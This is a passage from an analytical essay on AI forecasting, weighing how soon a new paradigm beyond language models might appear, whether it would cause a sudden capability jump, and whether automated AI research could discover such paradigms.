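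The method doesn't determine how large an idea has to be to count. Including smaller ideas makes the next one seem closer, but also lowers the gain to expect from it. The initial jump from reasoning models equaled a year of progress at most, so a 60% chance of a similar advance within three years is not a 60% chance of a large jump.

Lindy's law also uses only the time since the last discovery, not how often earlier ones came. Alexander's list has two ideas as large as deep learning or the transformer in the 59 years since 1967. If such ideas arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance of another within three years is about 10%. His list has three landmarks of any size since 2010, and at that rate the chance of another landmark within three years is 43%.

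The rule also implies that a discovery becomes less likely with each year that passes without one. Nine years after the transformer, the chance is about one in nine per year, and it would fall to one in 18 after another nine years without a discovery. Alexander expects the opposite, because the number of researchers is growing quickly and AI is starting to help them. He therefore treats the Lindy figures as an upper limit on the wait. That limit would be wrong if the remaining ideas are much harder to find, or if no better method exists.

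Even the date of the last discovery may be wrong, because the next large idea may already be in print but not yet recognised. Many people would probably have left the transformer off such a list in 2018, since nobody had yet built a very large one. Genewein and colleagues suspect that future paradigms may be just as hard to recognise at first.

The calculation is mainly a reason not to be confident that a new paradigm is decades away. It doesn't justify a precise probability or show whether such a paradigm would be enough for AGI or would cause a sudden jump in capability.

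### Whether a new paradigm would continue the old trend

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would probably start where language models stop and continue "at the same rate". He expects companies to keep scaling language models as long as that works. If progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying ideas they already had and then resume scaling with the best one. In that case, there would be no jump in capability, and extending the present trend would give a good forecast even if language models can't reach AGI.

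Reasoning models are only a partial test of Alexander's account. He describes a situation in which progress has completely stopped, and it hadn't before they arrived. They started only slightly ahead of the old trend on Epoch AI's index, so his account is nearly right about the starting point. But scores then rose about twice as fast as before, so it is wrong about the rate.

Simple arithmetic also makes an equal rate unlikely when a new method starts behind the old one, because it has to improve faster to catch up. Suppose language models score 100 on some index and gain 4 points a year, while a new method scores 80 and gains 12:

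| Years from now | Language models | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 2.5 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 120 | 140 |

If companies switch after two and a half years, progress becomes three times as fast, but there is no jump. If they don't notice the new method until year five, AI suddenly gains 20 points, equal to five years of progress at the old rate. The size of the jump depends on how long the best-equipped companies overlook the method, much as Christiano argued in 2018.

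Two of Alexander's own claims support the case for a jump. He thinks leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling works, which would give a better method more time to surpass existing ones unnoticed. He also points out that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building larger computing systems, which now exist. A successor that could use them immediately would avoid the delay that made the transformer's effect gradual.

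However, companies are also exploring alternatives. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable Intelligence and two world-model companies, World Labs and LeCun's AMI Labs, have together raised more than $6 billion. This makes it less likely that everyone will overlook a good idea for years. But Yudkowsky argued that what matters is how much money goes to the right approach, and these companies are pursuing several different ones, so one of them could still be the only group spending heavily on the method that works.

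### Forecasts of a breakthrough and of superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, has made a rough estimate for a more decisive kind of breakthrough. He suggested a chance of "maybe like 8%" a year of one that would lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two, after developers had scaled it up and adjusted it. If the chance stays the same each year,

$$P(\text{breakthrough within } t \text{ years}) = 1 - 0.92^{\,t}$$

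Kokotajlo's estimate implies a 22% chance within three years and 53% within nine, close to Alexander's 25% and 50% for an idea as large as the transformer. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because they estimated different things and had little data. Kokotajlo also made his estimate before the advances of 2026.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. He also thinks existing techniques might be enough with some innovation. These opinions are about whether the present paradigm will reach AGI, not how much warning a new one would give.

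The most prominent forecasts of late 2026 are mainly about how fast AI will improve once it can do AI research. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that short timelines were hard to reconcile with the industry's heavy spending on reinforcement learning. Companies were paying for practice tasks that taught models to browse the web or use Excel. He thought developers would not need to teach these skills in advance if they were close to a system that could learn as people do.

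By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His evidence includes Anthropic's statement that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

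Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models were about six years apart, so AI would end that year roughly five years ahead of the old trend. Faster progress throughout the year could produce this gain without any single discovery causing a jump.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked him and Kokotajlo about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI without more chips or much more outside data. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, described it as perhaps ten years of progress in six months and gave it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

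Kokotajlo expects problems such as language models' need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that. On this view, AI can take over research before anyone has found a human-like way of learning, and will then find one itself. This reverses the order in Byrnes's account, where people find the new paradigm first.

### AI as the discoverer

Whether AI can do this is uncertain because inventing a new paradigm is different from improving a known method. AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to make experiments much easier, but in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he doubts that this will make models "dramatically different in nature". A 2026 essay from Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, gives a bit under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of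 2028. It predicts especially strong performance on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

O'Neill thinks AI progress could stall if the transformer can't be improved further and existing AI can't invent a replacement. He distinguishes research with a clear, measurable goal from open-ended science, in which nobody can set the right goal in advance. He gives GPT as an example of the second kind. DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next token in large amounts of text. O'Neill sees this choice as a leap of human intuition rather than the result of optimising a score.

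Patel uses the transformer to argue the opposite. Before 2017, researchers knew that attention could carry information across long texts and let chips process them in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have combined the known ideas into a transformer two years earlier. AI is already good at finding combinations of this kind in mathematics, so it might have found the transformer sooner. The example gives weaker support to the claim that AI could have decided to train on text instead of games.

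*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers the objection that AI researchers would need a measure of general progress to aim at. It suggests tests that apply to any paradigm, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Such tests could help an automated researcher recognise a new system that learns efficiently, even if that system knew much less than a language model. But they would help only if the new method did well in an early, small version, and Byrnes expects that it may not.

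If AI did find new paradigms, it might find them sooner, which would make each jump smaller. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with training computation, roughly as *C*^0.28. That computation was growing about fourfold a year, so two years earlier developers would have had a sixteenth as much. Switching to the transformer at that point would have brought an initial gain about 2.2 times smaller, with more of the benefit coming later as computation grew.

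More frequent discoveries would also produce a smoother trend. If ideas of equal size arrive independently at an average of *n* a year, the typical variation from year to year is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of the average. With four ideas a year, progress would typically vary by 50%, but with 100 it would vary by only 10%. O'Neill compares AI progress to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip, which looks smooth but depends on countless separate inventions. Automated research could therefore bring new paradigms more often while making them harder to see on a graph, except as a steeper slope.

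This averaging works much less well if a few ideas produce far larger gains than the rest, as the history of the transformer suggests. Automated researchers may also share blind spots, especially if companies train them to improve existing scores. They could test thousands of changes to language models and still reject a promising method because its first version performed badly. Anyone who developed that method later would have larger data centres to run it on, so the jump in capability could be larger than if people had found it today.
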